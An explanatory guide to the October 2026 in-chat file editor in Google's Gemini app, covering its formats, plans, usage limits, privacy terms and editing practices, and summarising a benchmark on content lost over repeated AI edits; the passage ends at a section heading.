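# Editing Documents, Spreadsheets and Presentations Inside a Gemini Chat

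## What Google added on 29 October 2026

On 29 October 2026, Google added a file editor to the Gemini app, its AI chatbot. When a user asks the app for a report, a budget or a set of slides, the file now appears in the conversation, where the user can edit it by typing or by asking Gemini to make changes. Previously, users had to download a file before they could correct it, according to HelenTech's *Gemini アプリ、チャット内でドキュメントや PDF、スライドを直接編集可能に* (2026), a Japanese report on the launch. The editor handles documents, spreadsheets, slide decks, PDFs, plain text and code in a web browser, but only PDFs in the phone app.

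Google uses the name Gemini for both a chatbot and the AI models that produce its answers. People open the chatbot, called the Gemini app, at gemini.google.com or on a phone. The user types a question or instruction (a "prompt"), attaches a file or image if it helps, and submits it, according to Google's help page *Use Gemini Apps*. A Gemini model has learned from a very large amount of existing text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. The app offers several models, some faster and some more capable, so two people who give it the same instruction may get work of different quality.

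Google Workspace is Google's set of office applications, including Docs for documents, Sheets for spreadsheets, Slides for presentations and Drive for storing files. The name also covers the paid plans that organisations buy for their staff.

Google warns on the same help page that the app can make mistakes and tells users to double-check its answers. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, to measure how often AI systems make mistakes and to compare them. Benchmarks exist for AI editing of documents and spreadsheets, but most published scores are for models older than Gemini 4, and no known benchmark tests Google's new editor.

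The editor is now available to a great many people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app in February 2026, up from 450 million in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Gemini can now export files directly*. By November, *Gemini gains an in-chat editor for PDFs, Docs and Sheets* (Rijo, 2026) put the audience at a billion.

### Correcting one sentence, from Canvas to the editor

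Google has offered several ways to fix what Gemini writes. To see how they differ, suppose one sentence in a file puts a meeting on Tuesday instead of Thursday.

The oldest of these tools is Canvas, a workspace that opens beside the chat. Google brought it to Workspace customers in March 2025 for documents and code (*Try Canvas, a new way to collaborate with the Gemini app*, 2025). A user could change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" directly in the Canvas text, then export the document to Google Docs to work on it with colleagues.

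In October 2025 Google extended Canvas to slides. Users chose Canvas in the toolbar, asked for a presentation on a topic or from an uploaded document, and got a deck with a theme and pictures. Google pointed them to Google Slides for further refinement. To correct a wrong day on slide four, for example, a user exported the deck to Slides and typed the correction there.

That month, Google also let users make PDFs with LaTeX, a typesetting system common in the sciences. Users could view and download the PDF in the app, but they edited the document in Canvas. Google described the PDF view on phones as read-only.

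Google next gave Gemini more to do inside its office applications. On 10 March 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Google Docs upgrades now let you co-edit with Gemini* (2026), Google announced a tool in Docs that writes a formatted first draft from a description, using the user's email, stored files, chat messages and the web. 9to5Google called the result more "Canvas-like". Similar tools were coming to Sheets and Slides. Google's example for Sheets was a weekly staff schedule that maximises profit and fits people's availability and skills. In Slides, according to techyes' *Google workspace gemini ai docs sheets drive*, a user could ask for a new slide in the style of the existing deck or for changes to an existing slide.

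At this stage, the wrong day was easy to fix. The draft was already in a Google Doc, so the user could type over the word, or select the sentence and ask Gemini to rewrite it, as Google's help pages describe. But both edits took place in Docs, which didn't help someone who had started in the chatbot and wanted to stay there.

Google announced file generation in Gemini to Workspace customers on 27 April 2026, in *Move from conversation to creation with file generation in Gemini* (2026), and to the general public two days later, in *Generate files in Gemini* (2026). The feature let the app produce a Google Doc, Sheet or Slides deck, a Word or Excel file, a PDF, or a simpler format such as CSV, which stores a table as plain text, from one prompt. Google suggested exporting a budget proposal to Excel or condensing a long exchange with Gemini into a one-page PDF. For most formats, the user could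 then download the file or send it to Drive.

To correct the file, the user still had to download it, open it in Word or another program that suited the format, and change Tuesday to Thursday there. For a PDF, they needed a program that could edit PDFs. The correction also stayed outside the chat, so if the user went back and asked for another change, the new version would presumably still have Tuesday in it unless they uploaded the corrected copy or told Gemini about the mistake.

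With the in-chat editor, the user can expand the file to full screen, click on "Tuesday" and type "Thursday". The user can also highlight the sentence and ask Gemini to fix it, or ask it to revise the whole file.

The October release removed the download step. Qureshi (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Edit Your Docs, PDFs and Spreadsheets Right in Chat*, wrote that users no longer have to copy and paste text between a chat window and a separate document, but Google had promised much the same in April, and file generation had already eliminated most of the copying.

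The editing methods also have precedents. Users could already type into an AI draft in Canvas, and in October 2025 Google was inviting Sheets users to select a column and ask Gemini about its trends. Schenck (2026), in *Google brings richer document editing to Gemini on mobile and the web*, notes the overlap with Gemini's older document tools, but says the difference is that everything now happens within the Gemini app, with an interactive preview. That seems right, and if so, PDFs gain the most, because Docs, Sheets and Slides already gave the other main formats an editor with Gemini in it.

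### Google's two announcements

Google published two texts about the editor on 29 October, one for the public and one for administrators who manage company and school accounts. Rijo describes both.

The public one is an unsigned post on Google's Keyword blog, with four short paragraphs above a 39-second video. Google lists the file types, mentions the ways to edit them and gives one example, in which a user uploads handwritten lecture notes, asks for a PDF study guide, adjusts it by hand, has Gemini edit particular sections, and asks Gemini further questions.

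Rijo observes that this is a harder test than it looks. Photographed handwriting is harder to read than print, and lecture notes are full of abbreviations and diagrams. Any word that Gemini misreads can end up in the study guide, where it will look as tidy as the rest. Google gives no figures in the post for how often this happens or how accurately Gemini makes edits.

Google gives most of the practical detail in its note for administrators on the Workspace Updates blog, which covers what happens to each type of file, which kinds of account have the editor and how Google is staging the release.

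According to Rijo, Google has still not said how much editing a free account allows or which model does the editing for free users. Not knowing the model makes the editor harder to judge from outside, because a good benchmark score for one Gemini model is weak evidence about an editor that may use a different one.

Google has said more about Canvas. On its Canvas page, written when Gemini 3 was its most capable model, Google promises subscribers to its paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans access to Gemini 3 and a context window of 1 million tokens, which lets them work on much longer projects. The context window is the amount of material a model can take into account at once, and a token is a word or a piece of one.

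### How the editor relates to Canvas

Like Canvas, the editor displays work that Gemini has produced and lets the user alter it alongside a conversation. Google does not mention Canvas in the passages Rijo quotes from the consumer post, so it is unclear from them whether the editor will replace Canvas, runs on the same software or is a separate product.

To make slides in Canvas, the user selects Canvas from the toolbar and then asks for a presentation, but to get a file in the editor, the user only has to ask for it. Work in Canvas begins as a draft inside the Gemini app, which the user can export to Docs or Slides to turn it into a Workspace file. The editor starts from a file in a specific format, such as a PDF or a spreadsheet.

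Beyond office files, users can build a working prototype of a web app in Canvas and see it run. Canvas can also turn a report from Deep Research, Gemini's tool for longer research tasks, into a web page, an infographic, a quiz or an audio overview. Google's list for the in-chat editor includes code but none of these other outputs.

Gemini Enterprise, Google's version of Gemini for businesses, makes it harder to distinguish the in-chat editor from Canvas. Google Cloud's *Create documents, slides, and web apps in Canvas* explains that a requested document or slide presentation opens there in a "Canvas editor" to the right of the chat, so Google treats editing documents and slides as part of Canvas in that product. The consumer app may work differently, but its in-chat editor could plausibly use Canvas technology to edit finished files. The distinction matters to users mostly when they follow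 instructions, because a help page about Canvas may not describe what appears when Gemini generates a file.

### Which files the editor opens

Google's consumer post is about files that Gemini has made. It introduces the editor with an offer to "generate, preview, and edit files right within your chat", and press accounts follow the same order. Schenck describes users interacting with the preview after they have created a file. HelenTech covers the formats one by one, and each entry begins with Gemini producing the file. The user then checks the layout of a slide deck, previews a tracker or table, or edits a document by hand or by instruction.

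In the passages Rijo quotes, Google does not say whether the editor will also open a file that the user uploads or one already in Drive. The study guide example does not settle this, because the user uploads notes but the file that opens for editing is a new PDF made from them.

The example suggests a workaround. A user with an old Word report could attach it to a prompt, ask Gemini for a corrected version as a new document, and edit that version in the chat, because Gemini generated it. This is riskier than opening the report itself, because Gemini would be producing a second file and could drop a footnote, simplify a table or reword a paragraph that nobody asked it to touch. The user would need to compare the two versions, and would be wise to keep the original.

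If a file is already in Drive, it is safer to edit it in Docs, Sheets or Slides. Gemini is also available in those applications through a side panel, which Google expanded in September 2026 (Google, *Create content schedule events and coordinate tasks across Workspace*, 2026).

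## Accounts, devices, usage limits and privacy

According to Rijo, Google offers the in-chat editor to everyone who can use the Gemini app, on free and paid accounts and in every language the app supports. HelenTech had it working on personal and Workspace accounts by 30 October 2026. The phone app edits only PDFs, and Google now keeps its stronger models for people who pay more, so what a user can do with the editor depends on their device and plan. For confidential files, the type of account matters most because it determines whether human reviewers may read what the user uploads.

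### Which accounts qualify

Users have to sign in. In some places people can ask Gemini text questions without an account, but they can't upload files, and the Android app always requires an account. When Google introduced file generation in April, it also limited that feature to signed-in users.

A personal Google Account is enough. A work account needs a Workspace edition that qualifies for Gemini, and the user must be at least 18. A school account works only if the school's administrator has turned Gemini on. In April, Google set the minimum age for paid personal plans at 13 in most countries and at 18 in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

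Administrators can switch off the Gemini app for their organisation, but Rijo reports that there is no separate switch for the editor. A company that wants Gemini to answer questions but not produce or edit files must therefore either ask staff not to use the editor or switch off the whole app. Companies also had little time to decide, because HelenTech found that the day after the announcement the editor had already reached both organisations that get new features immediately and those that chose Google's slower schedule.

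### What each device can edit

In April, Google published a list of the formats Gemini can generate, and in October it published a list of the formats users can edit. The lists differ, and the table combines them. Markdown, which appears in both, is plain text with simple symbols for headings and bold type. RTF is an older word-processing format that keeps basic formatting.

| Format | Gemini can generate it | User can edit it in the chat on the web | User can edit it in the chat on mobile |
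|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google Docs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google Sheets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slide deck | Yes | Yes | No |
| Markdown (.md) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain text (.txt) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code | Yes | Yes | No |
| LaTeX (.tex) | Yes | Yes, according to HelenTech | No |
| Word (.docx) | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Excel (.xlsx) | Yes | Not stated | No |
| CSV (.csv) | Yes | Not stated | No |
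| Rich Text Format (.rtf) | Yes | Not stated | No |
| PowerPoint (.pptx) | As a download of a slide deck | Not stated | No |

Google has not said whether users can edit Word, Excel, CSV and RTF files in the chat. Its October list suggests they can't, because it says "all other formats" work on the web only and then names Docs, Sheets, slide decks, Markdown, text files and code. But the list may be incomplete, since it omits LaTeX, which HelenTech counts as editable. A user who needs a Word file could ask for a one-line test document and see whether it opens for editing. It is probably simpler to ask for a Google Doc or Sheet, edit that, and convert it to Word or Excel at the end.

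On a phone, it is safest to assume that only PDFs will work. The web version might offer more in the phone's browser, but Google hasn't said so. Google sends people to the web version when they try to open the Gemini app inside an Android work profile, the part of a phone that an employer manages.

As of April, Gemini could generate only one file per prompt, so a user who wants a report and a matching budget will probably need two prompts.

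### Which models each plan includes

Google has cut back the models on its cheaper plans since the beginning of October. In August the app offered three grades of model: Flash-Lite, which was fast and meant for everyday jobs such as summaries; Flash, which was more powerful; and Pro, which was the most advanced and usually the slowest.

Free accounts lost access to Flash and Pro on 9 October. Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the model that remained. 石井 (2026) reported that day in *予告通り。「Gemini」AIモデル/使用量上限変更適用* that the change had taken effect.

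Subscribers to Google AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan, have lost the Pro models too. 石井 also dated that change to 9 October, but *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google later emailed subscribers a date of 13 November. Plus subscribers keep Flash and Flash-Lite. They can continue an old chat that used a Pro model, but only with a different model, so a weaker model will make the remaining edits to any half-finished file in that chat.

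The more expensive plans have gained models from the Gemini 4 family. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and began adding it to the app for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. In *Gemini 4 Neon*, Aubard (2026) places the model between Hydrogen, which Google intends for quick everyday tasks, and Carbon, which is meant for long projects that need more reasoning. Aubard suggests trying Neon on several files with a specific request, such as a synthesis of three documents with a table. It is unclear whether free accounts have since received any Gemini 4 model.

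Google has not said which model edits files for free users. Flash-Lite is the obvious guess because it was the only model they could choose when the editor launched, but Google could run the editor on a different model from the one selected for the chat.

| Plan | US price per month | Models | Usage limit | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Flash-Lite | Standard | 32,000 tokens |
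| AI Plus | $4.99 | Flash-Lite and Flash | 2 times standard | 128,000 tokens |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | More advanced models, including Gemini 4 Neon | 4 times standard | 1 million tokens |
| AI Ultra | About $100 or $200 | More advanced models, including Gemini 4 Neon | 20 or 80 times standard | 1 million tokens |

The context windows for the free and Ultra plans date from April and may have changed. The AI Plus price is from November, as reported in InternetUA's *Google прибирає доступ до Pro-моделей із дешевої підписки Gemini* (2026); in May it was $7.99. At these prices, AI Pro costs four times as much as AI Plus for twice the usage. The models and the larger context window are better reasons to upgrade for someone who works on files.

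### How the usage limits work

Google used to cap the number of prompts a user could send in a day. According to its help page, on 17 May 2026 it began basing limits on the computation each request needs. Google's email to subscribers gave the date as 20 May, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini’s new usage limits are live, and users already seem frustrated* (2026). Users get an allowance that refreshes every five hours, and a weekly cap also applies. Someone who uses up the allowance can resume after the next refresh, unless they have reached the weekly cap. At launch the new system applied only to adults.

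When measuring usage, Google considers the complexity of the prompt, the features the user turns on and the length of the chat. It doesn't publish the allowance in a unit that users could convert into a number of files. The web app has a usage page, though in May it gave only a general overview. The app also warns users when they get close to a limit.

Long chats with large uploads use many tokens because the model processes the earlier conversation, including the files, each time it answers. Google equates 1 million tokens with about 1,500 pages of text, or roughly 670 tokens a page, so a 30-page report comes to about 20,000 tokens. Suppose a user uploads that report and asks for ten changes, and each request and its reply together add 1,000 tokens to the chat. The model processes about 21,000 tokens for the first change and 30,000 for the tenth, for a total of 255,000 across all ten. Without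 the report, the same ten exchanges would total 55,000 tokens in one chat, or 10,000 if each had its own chat.

These sums are only a rough guide to how much Google counts against the allowance. AI companies can store some of the work a model has done on a text and reuse it, so rereading the text takes less computation. But if Gemini writes out a whole ten-page file again after each request, every reply will add several thousand tokens instead of a few hundred.

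The same example shows how a chat can exceed the context window. By the twelfth request it would reach 32,000 tokens, the limit for free accounts in April. Google warns that beyond that limit, Gemini may not consider all of the material. It could miss a passage in the report or an instruction from early in the chat.

Users can use much less of their limit by uploading only the pages they need, putting several small corrections into one request and starting a new chat for each new job. A manual edit, such as changing Tuesday to Thursday, doesn't use the model, so it presumably doesn't count toward the limit.

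Google relaxed the usage limits within days, after users complained. Li (2026) reports in *Google adjusts Gemini’s new usage limits in response to complaints* that Google capped how much of a user's allowance a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro could consume, because complex prompts with large files had been exhausting it. Google also clarified that failed requests don't count against the limits, and it stopped counting prompts to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If that exemption still holds, free users might seldom reach a limit with ordinary text requests, since Flash-Lite is now the only model they have. But Google introduced the exemption five months before the editor existed, so it may not cover file edits.

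Li also notes that the app keeps the user's choice of model until the user changes it or reaches a cap, when the app may switch to a lighter model automatically. Models differ in how accurately they edit, so users may want to check the model name in the prompt box before asking for an important revision.

In December some AI Ultra subscribers complained that Google had cut their allowance. *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reports that one user who tracked the figures found that the weekly allowance on the larger Ultra plan fell about 40% after 1 December, from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300. The same user concluded that the five-hour limit no longer works as a hard cap, which would let a single heavy task use more of the week's allowance. These are users' measurements, not Google's. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* traces the complaints to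 users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, so they may not be good evidence about limits on editing files in the Gemini app.

Usage limits for work accounts depend on the Workspace edition. In April, Google still stated these limits as prompts per day, with up to 100 to the Pro model on Business Standard and up to 500 with the most expensive add-on, but those numbers may be out of date. The AI features inside Docs, Sheets and Slides also have usage limits.

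Uploads have separate limits. According to Rijo, a user can attach up to 10 files to one prompt, and each file other than a video can be up to 100 MB. Rijo also mentions a rolling limit on how much a user can upload and have analysed over time. A file under 100 MB can still be too long for the model. A 300-page report might take up only a few megabytes, but at Google's rate it comes to about 200,000 tokens, more than the context window on AI Plus can hold.

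### What happens to chats and files

Most paid Workspace editions come with what Google calls enterprise-grade data protections. On those accounts, Google promises that human reviewers won't read chats or uploaded files, and that it won't use them to improve its generative AI models. The promise covers cheaper editions such as Business Starter and Nonprofits as well as the Enterprise ones.

A work address doesn't guarantee this protection. Google excludes Essentials Starter, Workspace Individual, Cloud Identity and several other editions, and warns people who use them that human reviewers may read their chats and that it may use the chats to improve its products and machine-learning technology. To check which terms apply to a work or school account, the user can sign in to the Gemini web app and look for a shield icon in the prompt box. If the icon is missing, the account doesn't have the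 protection.

Personal accounts are covered by the same Gemini Apps Privacy Notice as the unprotected work accounts, so their owners can expect the same treatment. AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions provide more usage and better models, but nothing in Google's description of those plans suggests that they include the protections of a Workspace account.

Even with the shield, Google saves the conversation history of work and school accounts for 18 months by default. Only the administrator can change that to 3 or 36 months or turn history off, and users can't delete chats in the mobile app. Clearing the Gemini history in an application such as Docs doesn't remove anything from the Gemini app's history. People with personal accounts have more control over their history and should check the retention setting on the app's Activity page before uploading anything sensitive.

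They can also start a temporary chat, which work and school accounts don't offer. The chat won't appear in their recent chats or activity record, and Gemini won't use it to personalise later answers. This doesn't mean Google deletes it immediately, so anyone relying on a temporary chat for privacy should first read how Google handles the data. Users also lose access to the chat when they leave it, so if the editor works in temporary chats, they will need to download the finished file first.

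Where the user opens Gemini may also matter for regulated material such as medical records. In April, Google said that several compliance certifications were still pending for Gemini in Chrome, the version built into its browser, including one for HIPAA, the US health information law.

A confidential file belonging to someone else, such as an employer or client, should go into Gemini only if the shield is showing and the organisation's rules allow it. Otherwise, the user should remove the confidential parts first or keep the file out of Gemini. On a personal account, users should put their own private files into Gemini only if they wouldn't mind a stranger reading them.

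## Creating and editing a document or PDF

In Google's example, the user makes a PDF study guide by supplying handwritten notes, saying what kind of file to make and who it is for, checking the preview, revising the text, and downloading the result or saving it to Drive. The steps are the same for other documents, and mistakes are usually easiest to fix in the early steps.

### Getting a first draft

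On a computer, the user opens gemini.google.com, clicks "Add files" in the text box, attaches the notes and types a request. Attaching a source makes the result much easier to check, because a student can compare a study guide with the notes line by line. One of Google's sample prompts is a request to research King Charles spaniels and put the findings in a doc. Someone checking that document would have to look up each claim separately.

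The request should name the format, because otherwise Gemini may answer in chat text or ask whether the user wants a file. In April, Google suggested asking for an "in-depth study guide as a PDF in LaTeX format" with visuals, graphs and equations, according to the Tom's Guide article *Gemini can easily create Google Docs, PDF and other files in seconds*.

That prompt doesn't mention the reader. Someone who attended the lecture may need only a page of reminders, while someone who missed it needs explanations, and Gemini can't tell from the notes which of them it is writing for. A fuller prompt might be:

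> Make a PDF study guide of about six pages from these notes, for first-year biology students who missed the lecture. Keep the lecturer's order and include both diagrams. If you can't read a word or number, write UNCLEAR instead of guessing.

The last sentence will catch only some of the misreadings, because a model can misread a word without any sign of doubt.

It is best to ask for one file at a time. It is unclear whether Google's April limit of one file per prompt still applies. The limit wasn't on Google's help page in August, and a newsletter, AI Fire's *Gemini Workspace now creates downloadable files instantly*, claims that one prompt can produce 20 files in different formats. A user who needs several files could test whether the limit still applies by asking for two one-line documents. Even if both arrive, finishing one file before requesting the next keeps a mistake in the first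 draft from ending up in all of them.

When the preview appears, the user should check that the document is the right length, covers every page of the notes and has no sections that nobody asked for before correcting any sentences. If the draft is wrong in a basic way, changing the original prompt may be quicker than repairing the file. The user clicks "Edit text" beside the prompt, changes it and clicks "Update", and Gemini produces a new response. It makes sense to do this before typing any corrections, since the new file presumably won't contain them.

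### How a misread word gets into the study guide

Google had already used the study guide as an example in April. 9to5Google's *Gemini app can now generate Google Docs, PDF, Word, and other files* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the user uploads several pages of written notes and asks for the guide. Gemini has to read the handwriting and then write a new document from it, so a reading error can appear in several places.

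Suppose the notes describe red blood cells swelling in a hypotonic solution, which has less dissolved salt than the cells, but Gemini misreads "hypotonic" as "hypertonic", which means the opposite. The guide might then repeat the error in its text, a diagram label and the answer to a practice question, so a student who checked it for contradictions wouldn't find any.

Gemini might also detect the conflict, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about biology, and correct the misread word. But it could instead keep "hypertonic" and change "swell" to "shrink", which would make the sentence true but lose the lecturer's point about swelling.

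General knowledge is less help with details that appear only in the notes. If Gemini misreads an exam date of 17 March as 11 March, knowledge of biology won't reveal the error. The same goes for page numbers, room numbers and the results of a class experiment.

Someone with limited time should therefore check the numbers, dates, names and units against the handwriting first, then words such as "not" and "hypotonic", where a few letters reverse the meaning. Asking Gemini whether the date is right is a weaker check, because it may misread the same digit again or rely on the guide it has already written.

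For important notes, it is safer to ask first for a plain transcription, correct it against the handwriting, and then ask for a study guide based on the corrected text. This takes an extra prompt, but the user has to correct each misreading only once, before Gemini can repeat it in a diagram and an answer key.

### Three ways to edit

You can type into the draft, ask Gemini about a highlighted part, or ask it to revise the whole file. These options differ mainly in how much of the document they put at risk of unwanted changes.

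A manual edit is best when the user already knows the right words. To correct the exam date, the user replaces "11" with "17". Explaining the change to Gemini would take longer, and Gemini might also reword the sentence.

Typing shouldn't change the wording anywhere else, so if the old date also appears in a summary on the first page, the summary will still be wrong. The user should look for every occurrence of the old date and check that any day of the week beside it matches the new one. Extra words can also push a heading to the bottom of a page or split a table, so it is worth scrolling through the following pages after a longer insertion.

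A selection request is useful when a passage needs work but the user doesn't have a replacement ready. If a paragraph in the study guide is unclear, the user can highlight it and ask for a version that explains each step. Rijo points out that Google's description covers "text or visuals", so the user can also select a chart or picture in a PDF. A still from the editor in GadgetBond's *Google Gemini can now edit documents, PDFs, and spreadsheets* (2026) shows a similar request to display data as a graph instead.

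Users can also highlight text to ask questions about it. Qureshi gives the example of a student who highlights a difficult paragraph in the guide and asks for clarification. Asking Gemini to explain the paragraph without changing it makes a rewrite less likely. The explanation may draw on Gemini's general knowledge and differ from what the lecturer taught.

When Gemini rewrites a passage, the most likely mistake is a change of meaning. For example, it might simplify "Students may submit late only if the office receives a doctor's note before the deadline" to "Students with a doctor's note may submit late." The new version is easier to read but drops the requirement that the office receive the note before the deadline. To catch such changes, the user can copy the original passage before making the request and then compare the two versions, paying particular attention to words such as "only",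 "unless" and "before".

The new paragraph may also fit badly with the text around it. Gemini might write "salt water" where the rest of the guide uses "saline", or remove a definition that a later page relies on. Google doesn't promise in its announcement that Gemini will leave everything outside the selection unchanged, so it is sensible to read the neighbouring paragraphs too, and to glance at the rest of the file after the first few requests.

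A whole-file request is for changes that affect most of the document, such as a new reading level, a different tone or a translation. To make the study guide suitable for 14-year-olds, Gemini has to change vocabulary, sentence length and explanations on every page. Doing this one paragraph at a time would be slow and probably give uneven results.

It is also the riskiest kind of edit, because Gemini may rewrite any sentence in the file. "About 40% of patients improved, but the trial was small" could become "Many patients got better", which is simpler but loses both the figure and the warning. Gemini could also reword a quotation, shorten a list or undo an earlier correction. The user can reduce these risks by saying what must stay the same:

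> Rewrite this guide for 14-year-olds. Keep all numbers, dates, quotations and headings exactly as they are. Explain technical terms instead of removing them.

Gemini may not follow every part of that instruction. The user should download a copy before making the request and compare it with the result. A large drop in length is a warning sign. The user can also check that every heading is still there and that the numbers match. If the document is a contract or a medical leaflet, someone needs to reread all of it.

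Some corrections call for both asking Gemini and typing in the file. In the hypotonic example, typing the right word into one sentence would leave the diagram and the answer key wrong. The user could ask Gemini to correct the mistake throughout the file, then check each place and type in any corrections it missed.

When a document needs several kinds of change, it is best to make the broad ones first, because rewriting the whole file can undo careful work on a single paragraph. The Japanese news site GIGAZINE followed this order when it tried the editor. It had Gemini turn an article into a Google Doc, asked for a simpler version, and then changed the formatting by hand.

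GIGAZINE's trial shows that a user can combine Gemini's edits and manual edits in one document. It can't show how often Gemini loses something when it simplifies a text, since that would require carefully comparing many documents. The other launch reports offer little evidence about quality. HelenTech confirmed only that the editor was available, and Schenck asked readers to try it and report how well Gemini did.

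The user can also test whether Gemini takes account of manual edits by correcting one word by hand, asking Gemini for a small change elsewhere, and checking that the correction is still there. Google's study guide example mixes manual edits with requests to Gemini, which suggests that Gemini works from the current version of the file, but Google doesn't explain how Gemini handles those edits.

Once the text is right, the user can download the file or send it to Drive. The downloaded file is a separate copy, so later changes in the chat won't appear in it. The layout may differ from the preview, so it helps to open the file in the program the recipient is likely to use before sending it.

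### Why a PDF is harder to edit than a Google Doc

A Google Doc stores a paragraph as continuous text. Google Docs calculates where each line ends when it displays the page, and again whenever someone adds or deletes a word. If a new sentence makes the paragraph longer, everything below it moves down.

A PDF stores a finished page as instructions for drawing it, like "use 11-point Times, go to this position, and draw these letters". Positions are distances from the edges of the page, normally in units of 1/72 of an inch, so a US Letter page is 612 units wide and 792 high. Because these positions are fixed, a PDF looks almost the same on every computer and printer.

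It also makes small corrections awkward. Replacing "Tuesday" with the wider "Thursday" may make it overlap the next word if the file gives that word its own position. Adding a sentence is harder because the file may not record which lines belong to the same paragraph. An editing program has to guess which lines do, rearrange them and then move everything underneath.

Tables cause similar trouble because a PDF may store one as separate words and ruled lines. Fonts can also cause trouble because many PDFs save space by including only the characters the document uses, so a new letter may appear in a slightly different typeface. Some PDFs contain hidden tags that identify headings, paragraphs and tables, mainly for people who use screen readers. The tags help editing software interpret the page, but the text still has fixed positions.

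Google's announcement doesn't explain how Gemini deals with this. Gemini may change the PDF's drawing instructions directly, or it may keep an editable version of the document in the background, change that version and make a new PDF from it.

The second explanation seems more likely for files that Gemini created. According to Google's *Gemini Drops*, Canvas already worked in a similar way for PDFs made with LaTeX. An editable version in the background would also help explain why the phone app can edit PDFs but not formats that are easier to edit. This is a guess, and Google may use different methods for manual edits and for requests to Gemini.

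Users can get some idea of how the editor handles PDFs by adding a long sentence near the top of a test file. If the text below moves down and the page breaks change, the editor is laying out the document again. If the new words overlap the old ones or run off the page, it is probably keeping text in fixed positions.

If Gemini makes a new PDF each time, a correction on page one could move a diagram on page five, so the user should check every later page. If it edits the existing page directly, problems such as overlapping words, uneven spacing or a changed typeface are more likely to appear near the edit.

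### Choosing a document format

Google Docs is the best choice for most documents that still need work. The layout adjusts when someone changes the text, and colleagues can comment and make edits. A student making the study guide on a computer could ask for a Doc, correct the misreadings there, and then download it as a PDF. This avoids most of the difficulties of editing a PDF.

PDF is better for a finished document whose layout has to stay the same, such as a printed handout, a signed letter or a job application. It is also the only choice for editing in the phone app.

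Markdown is useful when the words matter more than the appearance of the page. Its symbols, such as a # before a heading, are simple enough that people can read the unformatted file. Programmers often use it for software documentation, and many websites and note-taking apps accept it. AI Fire recommends it for moving text between AI tools. Markdown offers almost no control over page breaks, margins or columns, so it is a poor choice for printed documents.

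Since October 2026, users have been able to preview Markdown files in Google Drive and to edit and comment on them in Docs without converting them, according to Austin Blake, who writes for the same site as Qureshi. A student could keep lecture notes in Markdown and still share them with classmates who use Docs.

LaTeX is mainly for documents with many equations, or for journals and university departments that require it. The author writes commands in a text file, and a program turns them into a finished page. The command `\frac{1}{2}`, for example, produces a typeset fraction. LaTeX also numbers equations and updates references to them automatically. However, a small typing error, such as a missing bracket, can stop the program from producing the page, and a beginner may struggle to find the error.

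Google's suggested "PDF in LaTeX format" can be confusing, because LaTeX is the source text and the PDF is the result. A PDF is enough for reading and printing the study guide. Editing the equations later in other software requires the LaTeX file and a program that can turn it into a PDF. For a guide with only two or three simple formulas, a Google Doc is less trouble.

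## Checking a document after repeated AI edits

If nobody notices a mistake in one of Gemini's edits, the next edit starts from a document that contains it, and Gemini may repeat the mistake elsewhere or build on it. After a long session, the document can contain several errors that are hard to spot because the text around them reads well.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage builds up over repeated AI edits. The three Microsoft researchers published their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026 and tested 19 large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind Gemini and similar chatbots. Two of the models were from Google. The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, from accounting and Python code to recipes, subtitles and sheet music. Each environment contains real documents from the web,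 five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

### How DELEGATE-52 finds errors

Grading an edited document usually requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing thousands of those would be expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided the problem by using only edits that a second instruction can reverse.

The accounting example uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. The second is to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so a missing expense or a changed amount means the model made an error.

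The model carries out each instruction in a new session, so it can't look back at the original. The next pair of instructions starts from the previous pair's output, and ten pairs make 20 interactions.

For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that scores how much of the original content survived, with 100 for a perfect match. It ignores differences that don't affect the meaning. For example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg in a recipe doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

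The score measures only whether the content survived, so a model could carry out the first instruction poorly and still score well if the result was easy to reverse. In about one in six of the individual steps sampled, models did only part of what the instruction asked. The published scores may therefore be slightly too high.

### How much content the models lost

The table gives scores for Google's two models and for the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the study. The last column is the percentage of runs with at least one serious failure, which the researchers define as a drop of 10 points or more in a single pair of edits.

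| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a serious failure by interaction 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 35.8 | 80.6% |

Small losses add up over repeated edits. A document that loses 1% of its remaining content at each step has about 82% left after 20 steps, which is close to the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it loses 5% at each step, it has about 36% left, which matches the result for Gemini 3 Flash.

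These averages make the damage look more gradual than it was. In most rounds the models preserved the document almost perfectly, and then in one round they lost 10 to 30 points or more. These serious failures accounted for about 80% of the lost content. Five clean edits in a row are therefore no reason to stop checking, although most runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro had no serious failures.

Weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, and the strongest models mostly by introducing errors into it. Checking a document's length won't catch a wrong price or date, so users of the strongest models need to read more closely.

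The gap between the two Gemini models is large enough that it matters which one does the editing. The study didn't include Flash-Lite, the model free users probably get.

### Longer documents, extra files and tools

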